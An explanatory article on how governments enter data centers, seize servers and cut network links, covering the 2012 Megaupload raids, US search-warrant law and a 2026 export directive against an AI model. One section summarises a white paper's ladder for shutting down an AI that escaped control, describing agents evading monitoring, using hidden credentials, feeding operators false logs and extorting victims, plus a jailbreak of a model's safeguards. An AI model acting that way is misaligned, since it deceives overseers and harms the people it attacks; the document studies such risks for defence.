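# Physical entry, server seizure and network isolation at data centers under legal order

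## What does taking physical control of a data center involve?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers, with the power, cooling and network links they need. Governments sometimes take control of one, or of a few machines inside one, under legal authority. Officials arrive with a court order, find the machines it describes, and copy their data, remove them or stop their owner from using them. They may also order the site disconnected from the internet. Criminal investigators did this long before the current AI boom, mostly to collect evidence. In the 2012 case against Megaupload, a file-storage service, US agents copied data from rented servers and left the servers in place. Governments might also take control of a data center to stop an AI computation that officials think is dangerous, but so far this use appears mainly in policy papers and draft laws.

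### What the building holds

Data center servers are usually housed in cabinets called racks. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, a rack holds several dozen computers plus their network switches and other equipment, and a large site has tens of thousands of computers. AI sites differ from older ones mainly in their chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, estimates that one site may need tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do very large numbers of calculations at once. An advanced GPU can draw 1,000 watts, about four times as much as an ordinary data center processor.

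Packing such chips close together makes them awkward to handle. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a data center without AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to cooling equipment outdoors. Removing one of these racks therefore means disconnecting pipes as well as cables. There are also many racks, since 100,000 GPUs fill nearly 1,400 of them at 72 per rack.

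Data centers get electricity from the grid, on-site power plants, or both, and usually keep diesel generators in reserve. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, include 238 emergency generators. A site's size is also commonly measured by its power. Some analysts call a data center "hyperscale" if it can draw more than 100 megawatts, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some projects exceed 1,000 megawatts.

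Data enters and leaves a data center by fiber-optic cable. Outside carriers typically bring their cables to a meet-me room, where technicians connect them to the customers' equipment. A network company called a transit provider then carries each customer's traffic to the rest of the internet. Many administrators also keep a separate connection, called out-of-band management, that lets them control machines when the main network is down. This connection is easy to overlook, and a site that still has one is not cut off from the outside.

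### Who holds what

Different companies often own the building and the machines, and four parties may be involved. The building owner holds title to the land and structure. A facility operator runs the power, cooling, guards and doors. A hosting company owns servers and rents them out, and its customer decides what runs on them and usually holds the passwords. In a colocation facility, the operator rents space, power and connections to several customers who bring their own machines, so there may be no hosting company. A large firm that builds its own data center can fill all four roles. Smaller organizations often rent space, equipment or services, according to a Congressional Research Service report on data center electricity.

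This division determines what an order can achieve. An operator can open a door and unplug a cable, but it generally cannot log in to a customer's server or decrypt what is on it. A customer can halt a program from another continent but cannot let anyone into the building. The landlord may be unable to halt the program or let anyone in. If customers share a room, officials who seize every machine in it would also shut down companies they were not targeting. According to the Institute for Progress, Google's first data center consisted of 30 servers in a 28-square-foot cage, in a space it shared with AltaVista, eBay and Inktomi.

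AI adds parties to the chain. A developer trains a model, a cloud provider often supplies the machines, and a third firm, the deployer, may run the model for its own purposes. A site's public name does not always show which company does what. The campus in Abilene, Texas, is generally known as OpenAI's Stargate project, but the infrastructure company Crusoe is building it. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, which allows for the two to be different companies. It also acknowledges that, once a site is finished, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers inside. An investigator may therefore know which developer to look for but not the address of the data center it uses.

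### Entry, seizure and isolation

Taking physical control of a data center can involve three separate acts: entry, seizure and network isolation. Entry means that officials go inside, with or without the operator's help. Entry alone lets them see what is there but does not change what the machines are doing. Seizure means taking legal control of machines or the data on them. Network isolation means closing every path by which the machines exchange data with the outside, and carriers can do some or all of this from off site.

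Officials can seize machines in place, barring the owner from using them, or disconnect them and take them away. They can also image the storage devices, making an exact copy that an examiner can later verify against the original, and let the owner keep using the machines.

The choice among these methods depends on what officials want to achieve. Imaging is often enough for gathering evidence, and it does the least harm to everyone else in the building. It does not stop a computation, because the owner keeps the original data and the machines keep working. Removal stops computation on the machines taken and denies the owner their use. It also erases their volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes and can hold encryption keys and running programs. Seizure in place denies the owner use of the machines without moving them, but they keep computing until someone halts them.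 Isolation has the most uneven effect. A complete cut locks out nearly all of a data center's customers, because they work from elsewhere, and it prevents a program inside from acting on the outside world. However, a program that already has its data on site can keep running.

Seizing a data center stops a developer from using the machines there, but it puts an AI model out of reach only if officials get every copy. A developer makes a model in a training run, in which many processors work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a stored state from which the run can resume. If officials halt the machines, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint. If a copy of that checkpoint is stored elsewhere and the developer has enough other processors, the run can continue there. Finished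 weights are even easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary drive, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware.

Running a model for users takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it, and a search for such a system might well lead to a few rented racks rather than a giant campus.

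### An order that needed no entry

Telling a developer to stop its model is easier than taking physical control of a data center. The US government came close to giving such an order in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US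 Order* (2026).

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear. Anthropic complied under protest, arguing that the weakness behind the order was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Its other models stayed available. Neither Anthropic nor the press reported officials entering a data center.

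The two sides then negotiated. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, trained in response, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 returned only for US organizations with federal approval.

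The letter took a widely used product off the market within hours, including the versions that customers reached through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, because the company obeyed. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so service could resume within a day of the government's consent. Any customer could check compliance by seeing that the model no longer answered, whereas outsiders cannot see whether a training run inside a closed building has stopped. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has since called the directive a blunt trade instrument that officials had to improvise with, but DW reported that the AI Kill Switch Act he co-sponsors would also work through the company, with no physical switch.

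### When officials have to go to the site

An order to the developer fails if the developer refuses it, if the developer cannot carry it out, or if nobody can verify that it has. Those are the cases in which a government that wants a computation stopped would need to deal with the building. (In an ordinary criminal search the reason is usually simpler: a suspect who gets a polite request also gets time to delete things.)

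Colgan and colleagues set out the options as a six-rung ladder for when an AI system has escaped its operators' control. They use "agent" to mean a system that pursues tasks on its own, and "credentials" to mean the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
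| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control of its own systems; a court order could help, but slowly |
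| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges (where networks swap traffic), colocation operator | Many private firms must act, one missed path can spoil the effort, and the legal powers fit poorly or lack any test in practice |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electric grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

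The paper focuses on the last rung, cutting grid power, but considers it a weak backstop at best. On-site backup kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. The paper concludes that if firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. That conclusion shifts the focus to rungs 4 and 5, where physical control belongs.

On rung 4 of the ladder, the operator shuts down its own facility, under a court order if necessary. Entry and seizure also fit on this rung, except that officers with a warrant do what the operator will not or cannot do. Compelled isolation is rung 5, and whether it can close every path in practice depends on cables and contracts. The sequence of the two rungs is debatable. A cooperative operator can unplug the carriers' cables in its meet-me room during the same visit, and officials might prefer to start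 there because reconnecting a cable is easier than restarting a hall full of servers.

Colgan and colleagues offer some evidence on how likely officials are to get that far up, but only for the first two rungs. They cite signs that agents in testing may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. For the other rungs they rely on a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation facility. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The original developer has no control over the agent or the hardware. In such a case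 the colocation operator may be the only party within reach that can physically stop the machines, and it probably doesn't know what its tenant is running.

The white paper names four ways the voluntary steps can fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned its owner's credentials and monitoring against them, or the people responsible may not agree in time that control has been lost. The paper argues that a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. Going to the site helps with the first three but not the fourth, because officers need an order before they can enter, and someone has to be convinced enough to sign it.

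Speed is another limit. Colgan and colleagues confine their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up on other machines, and they accept that some agents apparently can. A shutdown order is unlikely to work against those agents if they can move faster than officials can detect them and issue the order. A search team is slower still, because it must drive to the building and find the right rack after the order is issued.

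## What happened to Megaupload's servers in 2012?

Megaupload was a file-storage website co-founded by Kim Dotcom, a German-born businessman living in New Zealand. Users who uploaded a file received a web link that anyone could use to download it. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *United States v. Megaupload Limited* (2012), the basic service was free, paying members got faster downloads, and the company paid users whose uploads became popular. US prosecutors alleged that the company had designed the business to spread pirated films, music and software. The company claimed in its advertising to have 150 million registered users and to account for 4% of all internet traffic.

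The company kept these files on servers leased from Carpathia Hosting in Virginia, Cogent Communications in Washington, D.C., and Leaseweb in the Netherlands, among others. Most of the detail about the US machines comes from the parties' early 2012 filings in the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, where they argued over who should look after the data. They disagreed about the law and the money but hardly at all about what the agents had done.

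### The arrests and the searches

On January 5, 2012, a grand jury in Virginia indicted seven people and two companies for racketeering, copyright infringement and money laundering. The court kept the indictment sealed, or secret, for two weeks. Sealing gives police time to prepare arrests before suspects can move money or delete files.

Police acted in several countries on January 19, and a U.S. Department of Justice press release from that day, *Justice Department Charges Leaders of Megaupload with Widespread Online Copyright Infringement* (2012), lists the measures. New Zealand police arrested Dotcom and three colleagues, Finn Batato, Mathias Ortmann and Bram van der Kolk, in Auckland. Officers carried out more than 20 search warrants in the United States and eight other countries and seized about $50 million in assets. They also targeted sites with Megaupload servers in Ashburn, Virginia;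 Washington; Canada; and the Netherlands. The court in Alexandria ordered the seizure of 18 domain names.

Carpathia Hosting later told the court in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) that its servers numbered 1,103 across the United States and Canada. Nearly 570 of them were in Ashburn, in a data center where Carpathia leased space from the colocation company Equinix, so three different parties held the building, the servers and the files. The indictment put the amount of data at about 25 petabytes, or 25 million gigabytes. Carpathia's figure was about 28 petabytes, and its lawyers told the court that the difference was immaterial at that scale. The two figures work out to between 22 and 26 terabytes per server.

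In Ashburn, the agents copied some servers and took selected data from others, but removed none. In Toronto, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police removed the servers at the request of the United States and still had not returned them two months later. The filings do not include the reason for using both methods on one hosting company's servers in the same investigation, or the number of machines in Toronto.

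Carpathia's lawyers wrote that the government had "seized" the servers in Ashburn. Prosecutors described their actions as executing a search warrant and acquiring evidence, but they also told the court that the servers were no longer in their custody once the copying was done. This implies that the servers had been in government custody until then. If so, they were under seizure in place for up to eight days.

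### The letter of January 27

At the end of the eight days, MacBride and Prabhu (2012), the US Attorney for the district and the head of that office's cybercrime unit, wrote to the defense lawyers that agents had finished their searches at Carpathia and Cogent. They said the government had no continuing right to access the servers, which the two hosting companies now controlled. The defendants would have to arrange any access with those companies. In the letter's last sentence, they mentioned that the companies might begin deleting data as early as February 2, six days later.

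That sentence caused an uproar. Techdirt's *Megaupload Points Out That The Feds Want To Destroy Relevant Evidence*, which was sympathetic to the company, reported that federal officials had told Carpathia it could destroy the data. The actual wording was milder. MacBride and Prabhu said what they understood the hosting companies might do. They neither ordered nor requested deletion, but they did nothing to prevent it. Carpathia's lawyers thought their client had no legal obligation to preserve anything, so after January 27 whether the files survived depended on the goodwill of companies that were no longer being paid to store them.

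On February 1 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to the parties on behalf of a user and asked them to preserve lawful files. The hosting companies agreed to hold off on deleting data for a while, according to a message from Megaupload's lawyer that the Digital Media Law Project cites.

### What took the site offline?

Judging from the filings, the server search probably wasn't why Megaupload stopped working for the public on the day of the raids. The domain order, the arrests, the freezing of funds and the search all happened at nearly the same time, so nobody can separate their effects completely.

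The domain order is the most likely cause of the immediate outage. A browser uses a site's name to look up the numerical address of a server, so whoever controls the name can send visitors elsewhere or nowhere, even if every server is still running. Network engineers described the event in those terms at the time. *Megaupload.com seized* (Gelobter, 2012), a message sent to a network operators' mailing list that evening, listed the names in the order. They included minor addresses such as megastuff.info and megaworld.mobi, so the company could not have sent its users there instead.

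The search fits the facts less well. Agents removed nothing in Ashburn, and as late as March Carpathia was paying to keep the servers in what its lawyers called powered and networked facilities. SiliconANGLE's *Carpathia Seeks Government Help In Retaining Sized Megaupload Files* (2012) reported that the files still existed at the hosting companies but that users could not access them. The Toronto machines are an exception, since removing them certainly took them out of service.

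However, the blogger Cubrilovic noticed that a Megaupload mail server at Carpathia had stopped responding, although its entry in the domain name system still pointed there. The loss of a domain name would not by itself explain that. Agents may have halted the machine to copy it, Carpathia may have switched it off after ending the contract, or it may have been out of use before the raids. One unresponsive mail server is weak evidence about the hundreds of machines that delivered files to the public.

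The domain order probably closed the site to the public, and the arrests and the asset freeze probably kept it closed. A domain order alone might not have kept the service down for long, because an operator with working servers can register a new name, perhaps in another country, and point it at the same machines. The arrests made that much harder because they included Ortmann, the chief technical officer, and van der Kolk, who was in charge of programming. The freeze then removed the means to pay for hosting. By Gelobter's reading of the indictment, Cogent alone received around $1 million a month for bandwidth or hosting. Carpathia ended its contract with Megaupload shortly after the court unsealed the indictment, and from late January it bore the cost of the servers itself.

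The case is therefore a poor precedent for stopping a computation by entering a data center. The Ashburn search collected evidence, while measures taken elsewhere shut down Megaupload's service. The fastest of those measures would not have stopped an AI training run, which doesn't depend on website visitors.

### What it cost to keep the servers

When a customer stopped paying, Carpathia normally wiped the servers and rented them to someone else or sold them. This time it didn't, because several parties had said they had an interest in the data. On March 20 it asked the court for help. U.S. prosecutors disputed parts of the bill in the *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012), filed on April 2.

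| Item | Carpathia's figure | The prosecutors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the servers powered and networked at Equinix | Over $9,000 a day | This lease was ending on April 6 |
| Moving them to a data center that Carpathia owned | $65,000 | Possibly a bookkeeping entry and not a payment |
| Storing them there | Over $37,000 a month | An "allocated" cost, so apparently no money changed hands |
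| Value of the hardware on Carpathia's books | About $1.25 million | Carpathia was not losing revenue by using space that was otherwise vacant |

By the time it filed its motion, Carpathia had spent roughly half a million dollars at the Equinix rate. At that pace, the storage bill would have exceeded the book value of the hardware in less than five months. The move was worth its $65,000 cost because it cut the monthly bill to about a seventh of what it had been.

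The prosecutors' objection has some force against the $37,000, which looks like an internal charge for floor space, but not against the earlier rent of $9,000 a day. They accepted for the sake of argument that Carpathia had been paying that rent, and they gave no reason why a company that nobody had accused of anything should bear it. They said the money was a private matter between Carpathia and its former customer, Megaupload, which could not pay because the government had frozen its funds.

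### Who should have the data?

Carpathia Hosting gave the court three options. The parties to the criminal case could take the servers and compensate Carpathia, they could reimburse it for moving and storing them, or the court could let it wipe them after a short period for copying. Its lawyers stressed that Carpathia owned only the hardware and could delete the data, but could not log in, search the files or hand any of them over.

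The lawyers relied on *United States v. Salad*, a decision by the same court about a yacht. They said the government had seized the yacht under a warrant and released it, and the court had then made the government retake control of it so that a defendant could inspect it. The prosecutors, however, said that the United States had still possessed the yacht, and that the request came from a defendant who would otherwise have had only photographs and videos to examine. In Megaupload's case, they argued, the government had made exact copies and the defense's own experts had already visited the servers.

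The U.S. government also argued more broadly that while a subpoena can oblige a hosting company to collect and produce data, a search warrant obliges it only to let agents in to collect the data themselves. In the prosecutors' view, once the agents had finished, Carpathia and the government had no further obligations to each other. The prosecutors added that the defendants had no right to see the prosecution's evidence until they appeared in court in Virginia, and that the defendants were delaying that appearance by fighting extradition. On using the frozen money to pay for storage, the prosecutors said the money might eventually have to go to the victims.

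Megaupload wanted the servers, telling Carpathia that it needed the data for its defense and wanted to return files to its customers. It promised to open the data only for the litigation and to maintain the machines until the case ended. The two companies reached an initial agreement on a transfer. A defense consultant had gone in to copy some of the data, but the defense had not copied everything it considered relevant and may not have been able to.

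In a filing quoted by Techdirt, Megaupload's lawyers argued that the government had selected a tiny fraction of the 1,100 servers and was content to see the rest destroyed, whether or not their contents would help the defense. The lawyers estimated all the defendants' frozen assets at well over $100 million, including more than $60 million in cash, and complained that the company could not spend any of it on preserving evidence.

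The prosecutors had already dismissed the idea of helpful evidence on the uncopied servers as speculation. Their April 2 response said that the defense lawyers had admitted at a February 9 meeting that they had never spoken with any of the defendants and had no actual knowledge of helpful evidence on the servers. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the servers held such evidence. Prosecutors can use a sample they chose to show that a site held pirated films, but a defendant who wants to show that most customers used the site lawfully needs all the files, or at least a sample the prosecutors didn't choose. Nobody can know what such a sample would contain before looking at it.

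The Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade body, asked Carpathia on January 31 to keep the data because the studios might want to sue. But it also objected to letting Megaupload or any other third party have it. The studios argued that they owned much of what was on the servers, and that Megaupload might ship the machines abroad or use them to start again. The prosecutors shared these worries. They also had seen no detailed plan for a safe transfer, and had heard from several sources that the servers might contain child pornography, which would make them illegal to hand over. Megaupload's lawyers replied that, if so, the government was doing nothing while someone erased the evidence of a serious crime.

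The EFF represented customers who had done nothing wrong. One of them, Kyle Goodwin, filed a brief on March 30 that supported Carpathia's motion and asked for additional relief for himself. The prosecutors called his situation unfortunate but said that a criminal court was not the place to resolve it. They noted that Megaupload had warned users in its terms of service not to keep their only copy of a file on the site, and had reserved the right to shut down without notice. They said users who felt wronged could approach Carpathia or bring a civil suit.

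That advice was little help to someone in Goodwin's position. Carpathia could not open the files, so it could not find and return one customer's. Megaupload presumably could have, but the government opposed giving it the machines. The warning in the terms of service fairly counts against anyone who kept their only copy online, but it carries more weight against a claim on Megaupload than against a request that officials give people a chance to collect their property.

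The government's position on custody was the weakest part of its case. It disclaimed all control over the servers but objected to what their owner, Carpathia, proposed to do with them. The objection was made in an email and was not a court order, but Carpathia's lawyers told the court that their client did not want to act over any government objection unless the court told it to. In practice the objection worked much like an order, except that the government did not have to justify it to a judge beforehand or pay the resulting costs.

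### What became of the files

The court scheduled an April 13, 2012 hearing on Carpathia's motion. According to ZKM, a German center for art and media, Carpathia kept storing the servers while the US government blocked their transfer to Megaupload or its users. ZKM puts the continuing cost at roughly $9,000 a day, but that was the Equinix rate, and Carpathia had expected to pay far less after its move.

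In June 2013 Leaseweb wiped 690 of the Dutch servers, which held petabytes of files that mostly belonged to European users. ZKM reports that Leaseweb did this without notifying Megaupload's lawyers and that Dotcom called it a "data massacre." It also reports that the US government had told both Leaseweb and Carpathia they could delete the data once the examination was over. The January 27 letter dealt only with Carpathia and Cogent, so any such message to Leaseweb must have been separate.

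The prosecution could proceed without the lost files. In November 2013, Judge Liam O'Grady ordered the government to notify copyright owners who might be victims. The notice, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release For Victim Notification*, describes databases of uploads that both the prosecution and the defendants could access. The databases contained a 32-character code, computed from the file's contents, for every file that users had uploaded or tried to upload. A studio could compute the code for its own copy of a film and look for a match.

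The list of codes filled a text file of more than 8 gigabytes, too large for the government to post online in full but about three million times smaller than the 25 petabytes at Carpathia. At 32 characters per line, it would have had room for around 240 million entries. The list is strong evidence of which films were on the site, which helps explain why prosecutors could copy the data selectively, but users can't recover their files from it.

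### Where the criminal case stands

The US prosecution continues, but it no longer involves most of the original defendants. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026) recounts what happened to four of them. Dutch police arrested Andrus Nomm, a programmer, in January 2012. He agreed to go to the United States, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day. Batato became terminally ill, the United States dropped its extradition request for him in 2021, and he died the next year. Ortmann and van der Kolk pleaded guilty to equivalent offenses in New Zealand. In June 2023 a judge there sentenced Ortmann to two years and seven months in prison and van der Kolk to two years and six months.

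As part of their cooperation, the two men let the authorities send the United States the computers and other devices that police had seized from them in 2012. Litigation and encryption had hindered American efforts to obtain and analyze these devices, so US investigators got very little of their contents for about ten years after the seizure. Dotcom fought a similar transfer, but New Zealand's Supreme Court refused to hear his challenge to sending original devices abroad, as The Lawyer Mag's *Supreme Court approves transfer of seized devices for US extradition case* reported.

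Dotcom has never stood trial. In 2020 the Supreme Court found him eligible for extradition on 12 of the 13 charges in the expanded indictment, all except money laundering. The justice minister ordered his surrender in August 2024, after a US legal expert advised that a conviction could bring between 30 and 150 years in prison. Dotcom asked the courts to overturn both that order and the New Zealand police's refusal to charge him in New Zealand, as they had charged his two colleagues. He lost in the High Court in September 2025 and in the Court of Appeal on July 1, 2026.

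One reason for rejecting a trial of Dotcom in New Zealand was the volume of evidence in the United States, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Courts roundup 2 July* (2026). *Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US from New Zealand* (Pal, 2026) reported that he was still on bail. He has since applied for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court (Courts of New Zealand, *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police*, 2026). Under the rules that the prosecutors cited in 2012, he can demand to see their copies of the servers only after he appears in the Virginia court. At the time of the July ruling, more than 14 years after the search, he had not appeared there, and no trial had tested whether the agents in Ashburn copied enough.

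## What legal order lets officials enter a data center and take its machines?

In the United States, officials who want to enter a data center without its operator's consent usually need a search warrant, a court order authorizing them to search a named place and seize specified items. The agents who copied Megaupload's data in Ashburn had a warrant. Other orders can make a company hand over data, stop an activity or help with a search, and forfeiture law can transfer ownership of machines to the government. Nearly all of these tools depend on somebody having broken a law, so they are poorly suited to an AI training run that is dangerous but legal.

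### How a search warrant works

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a warrant only if an investigator swears to facts that amount to probable cause and the warrant specifically describes the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure sets out the warrant procedure in federal cases.

Probable cause is much less than proof. It is a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime, or something else they may lawfully seize, in a particular place. In an ordinary hacking case, an investigator gets the attacker's internet address from the victim's records and asks the network company for the name and street address of the customer who was using it. In a data center case, that customer may be a hosting company, so the investigator must also ask which building, and preferably which rack, holds the server.

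Investigators who cannot say where a computer is may be refused a warrant to search it. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes a court that rejected a Justice Department application for this reason. The court found that the search would have fallen outside Rule 41 and violated the Fourth Amendment's requirement of a particular description. A 2016 amendment lets judges authorize remote searches of some computers whose users have hidden their location, but officers who want to enter a building must still name it.

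A colocation facility, like an apartment building, houses separate tenants under one roof. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), Baltimore police had a warrant for a third-floor apartment and discovered during the search that the floor had two. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the mistake was reasonable, but said officers must stop once they know, or should know, that they are in the wrong unit. By that reasoning, a warrant for one customer's cage does not cover the next cage, and agents who knew about the other tenants beforehand could hardly claim a reasonable mistake.

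The warrant's description of what to seize largely determines whether officers take the machines or only copy their data. Rule 41 covers evidence of a crime, contraband, the proceeds of crime, and property that someone used or meant to use to commit a crime. If a server only holds a suspect's business records, the warrant should describe the records, and a copy will normally be enough. If someone used the server to break into other computers, it is a tool of the crime and officers can take the machine itself. In *Davis v. Gracey* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld the seizure of equipment that ran an electronic bulletin board distributing obscene material, reasoning that the equipment was more than a container for files. Processors running a hacking campaign would probably also count as tools of the crime, but the company's payroll server in the next rack would not.

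Investigators cannot ask for everything on a site unless they have probable cause to believe that crime pervades the whole business. Courts have enforced this limit even for a single home. In *United States v. Riccardi* (2005), police investigating harassing phone calls had a warrant for all of a man's storage media that did not limit which files they could look for. The appeals court found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

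The government normally applies to a magistrate judge, who hears from no one else. As the Criminal Rules Advisory Committee's *Report to Standing Committee* (2005) described the rule, the judge must issue the warrant if there is probable cause, so the inconvenience of a search is not in itself a reason to refuse. A judge can generally issue warrants only for property within one federal district, though the report listed exceptions for property that may move before officers reach it and for terrorism investigations. Searching a developer's machines in both Virginia and Texas would therefore ordinarily require two warrants from two judges, and agents would have to coordinate the warrants to arrive at both sites at once.

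Officers then have up to 14 days to carry out the search, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless the judge permits other hours. They leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what they took, and file an inventory with the court. For an electronic search, the inventory may list only the storage devices that officers seized or copied, not the files on them. A judge can let officers delay telling the owner about the search, at first for up to 30 days, if immediate notice would endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Delay makes sense when officers copy data secretly but not when they remove a server, since the customer would soon notice it was missing.

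### Copying first and reading later

Officers first seize or copy the storage media and then search them, usually in a laboratory, for what the warrant describes. They work in two steps because an examiner may need weeks to go through a drive and because using a running computer changes what is on its disk. In *Regulating Search Warrant Execution Procedure for Stored Electronic Communications*, Dennis attributes the procedure to the volume of electronic data.

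Since December 2009, Rule 41 has expressly allowed officials to seize or copy storage media first and review the contents later. The 14-day limit applies only to the seizure or on-site copying, and the rule sets no deadline for the review. A suggestion published by the Colorado Judicial Branch would add the same wording to that state's rules. Federal courts have accepted reviews that began ten months after a seizure. Some magistrate judges write their own deadlines into warrants, and a court can exclude evidence if agents miss one. In *United States v. Brunette* (1999), agents had 30 days to examine several computers and got a 30-day extension. They started on the last machine two days late, and the court threw out what they found on it.

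Copying whole drives also gives investigators a lot of data they had no grounds to ask for. In the best-known dispute over this, federal agents investigating steroids in baseball had a warrant for ten players' drug test results, held by a company called Comprehensive Drug Testing. In 2004 they copied a directory that also contained results for hundreds of other players, and the case agent looked through it. The government argued that the plain view doctrine covered the other results, because it lets officers seize incriminating things they come across during a lawful search. The players' union and the company asked for the data back, and several judges ordered the government to return it.

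In 2009 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld those orders. It also told judges in its region to require the government to give up the plain view argument in computer searches and to have someone other than the case agents separate the relevant data from the rest. A year later the court issued a revised opinion that moved these instructions into a concurrence, which is not binding.

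Courts disagree about whether judges should limit a digital search in advance or review it afterward. Some appeals courts have upheld warrants without a search plan. Prosecutors oppose advance limits, arguing that nobody can tell what a file contains without opening it and that suspects mislabel files on purpose. Supporters of limits reply that if investigators must always open every file, and everything they open is in plain view, a warrant for ten people's records becomes a warrant for everyone's. The argument for limits is stronger for a hosting company than for a suspect's laptop, because most of the company's data belongs to people outside the investigation.

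Rule 41(g) lets anyone harmed by an unlawful search, or by losing the use of seized property, ask the court in the district of the seizure to order the property's return. The court may attach conditions, such as letting investigators keep a copy. In late 2025 a federal judge in Washington applied the rule to copies. The government had obtained a complete image of law professor Daniel Richman's computer in a leak investigation, kept it for years after the investigation ended, and searched it again without a warrant. The judge ruled that this was an unreasonable seizure and ordered the government to return the material, except for one classified document.

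Rule 41(g) is less useful once the government has released the machines. After the Ashburn search, U.S. government lawyers told the court that Carpathia had cited no case granting relief to a third party that, for reasons unrelated to the criminal case, preserved data once subject to a warrant.

### Searching people who have done nothing wrong

Officials with a warrant can search a data center even though its operator is usually innocent of whatever its customer did. The leading case is *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). In April 1971, demonstrators at Stanford University's hospital injured several police officers, and the student newspaper published photographs of the protest. Police got a warrant and searched the newspaper's darkrooms, filing cabinets, desks and wastebaskets for more pictures that might identify the attackers. They found only the photographs the paper had already printed.

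The newspaper sued, arguing that police should have to use a subpoena when the holder of evidence is not a suspect. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three. It held that the test is whether there is reason to believe the evidence is in the place to be searched, regardless of the owner's guilt or innocence. The Court added that police often don't know who is involved early in an investigation, and that an apparently innocent third party may sympathize with the culprit or warn him.

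Congress responded with the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for the unpublished work of people who intend to publish it. The act also required the attorney general to write guidelines for searches of other innocent third parties. The guidelines say federal officers should not use a warrant to get documents, including electronic ones, from a disinterested party unless a subpoena or a request would seriously endanger the material. They can allow a raid on a data center, since a customer with remote access can delete files in minutes. The guidelines don't cover tools of crime, and a court will not exclude evidence because officers ignored the guidelines.

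*Steve Jackson Games v. United States Secret Service* tested the 1980 Act on a small hosting operation. In March 1990, agents looking for a document stolen from a telephone company searched a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas, because one of its employees was a suspect. They took computers that held the draft of a forthcoming book, and another that ran a public bulletin board with 162 unread private messages. The agents kept the material for months, even though they learned almost at once that the company was a publisher.

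In 1993 a judge awarded the company about $51,000 for lost sales and expenses under the Privacy Protection Act, and $1,000 to each individual plaintiff under the law on stored electronic communications. The next year an appeals court ruled that taking unread mail from a disk was not an interception, so the stricter wiretap law did not apply.

The case, often cited as a limit on server seizures, limits them only modestly. It makes the government pay damages afterward but does not stop the search, and $51,000 would not deter an agency that thought a data center was dangerous. In *Guest v. Leis* (2001), another appeals court narrowed it further. The court found no liability where protected material was stored on a suspect's computer alongside criminal evidence, a description that could fit nearly any large server.

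### When the company does the work

A warrant lets agents collect the data themselves, while a subpoena orders the company to gather specified records and deliver them, usually by a set date. Before complying, the company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena.

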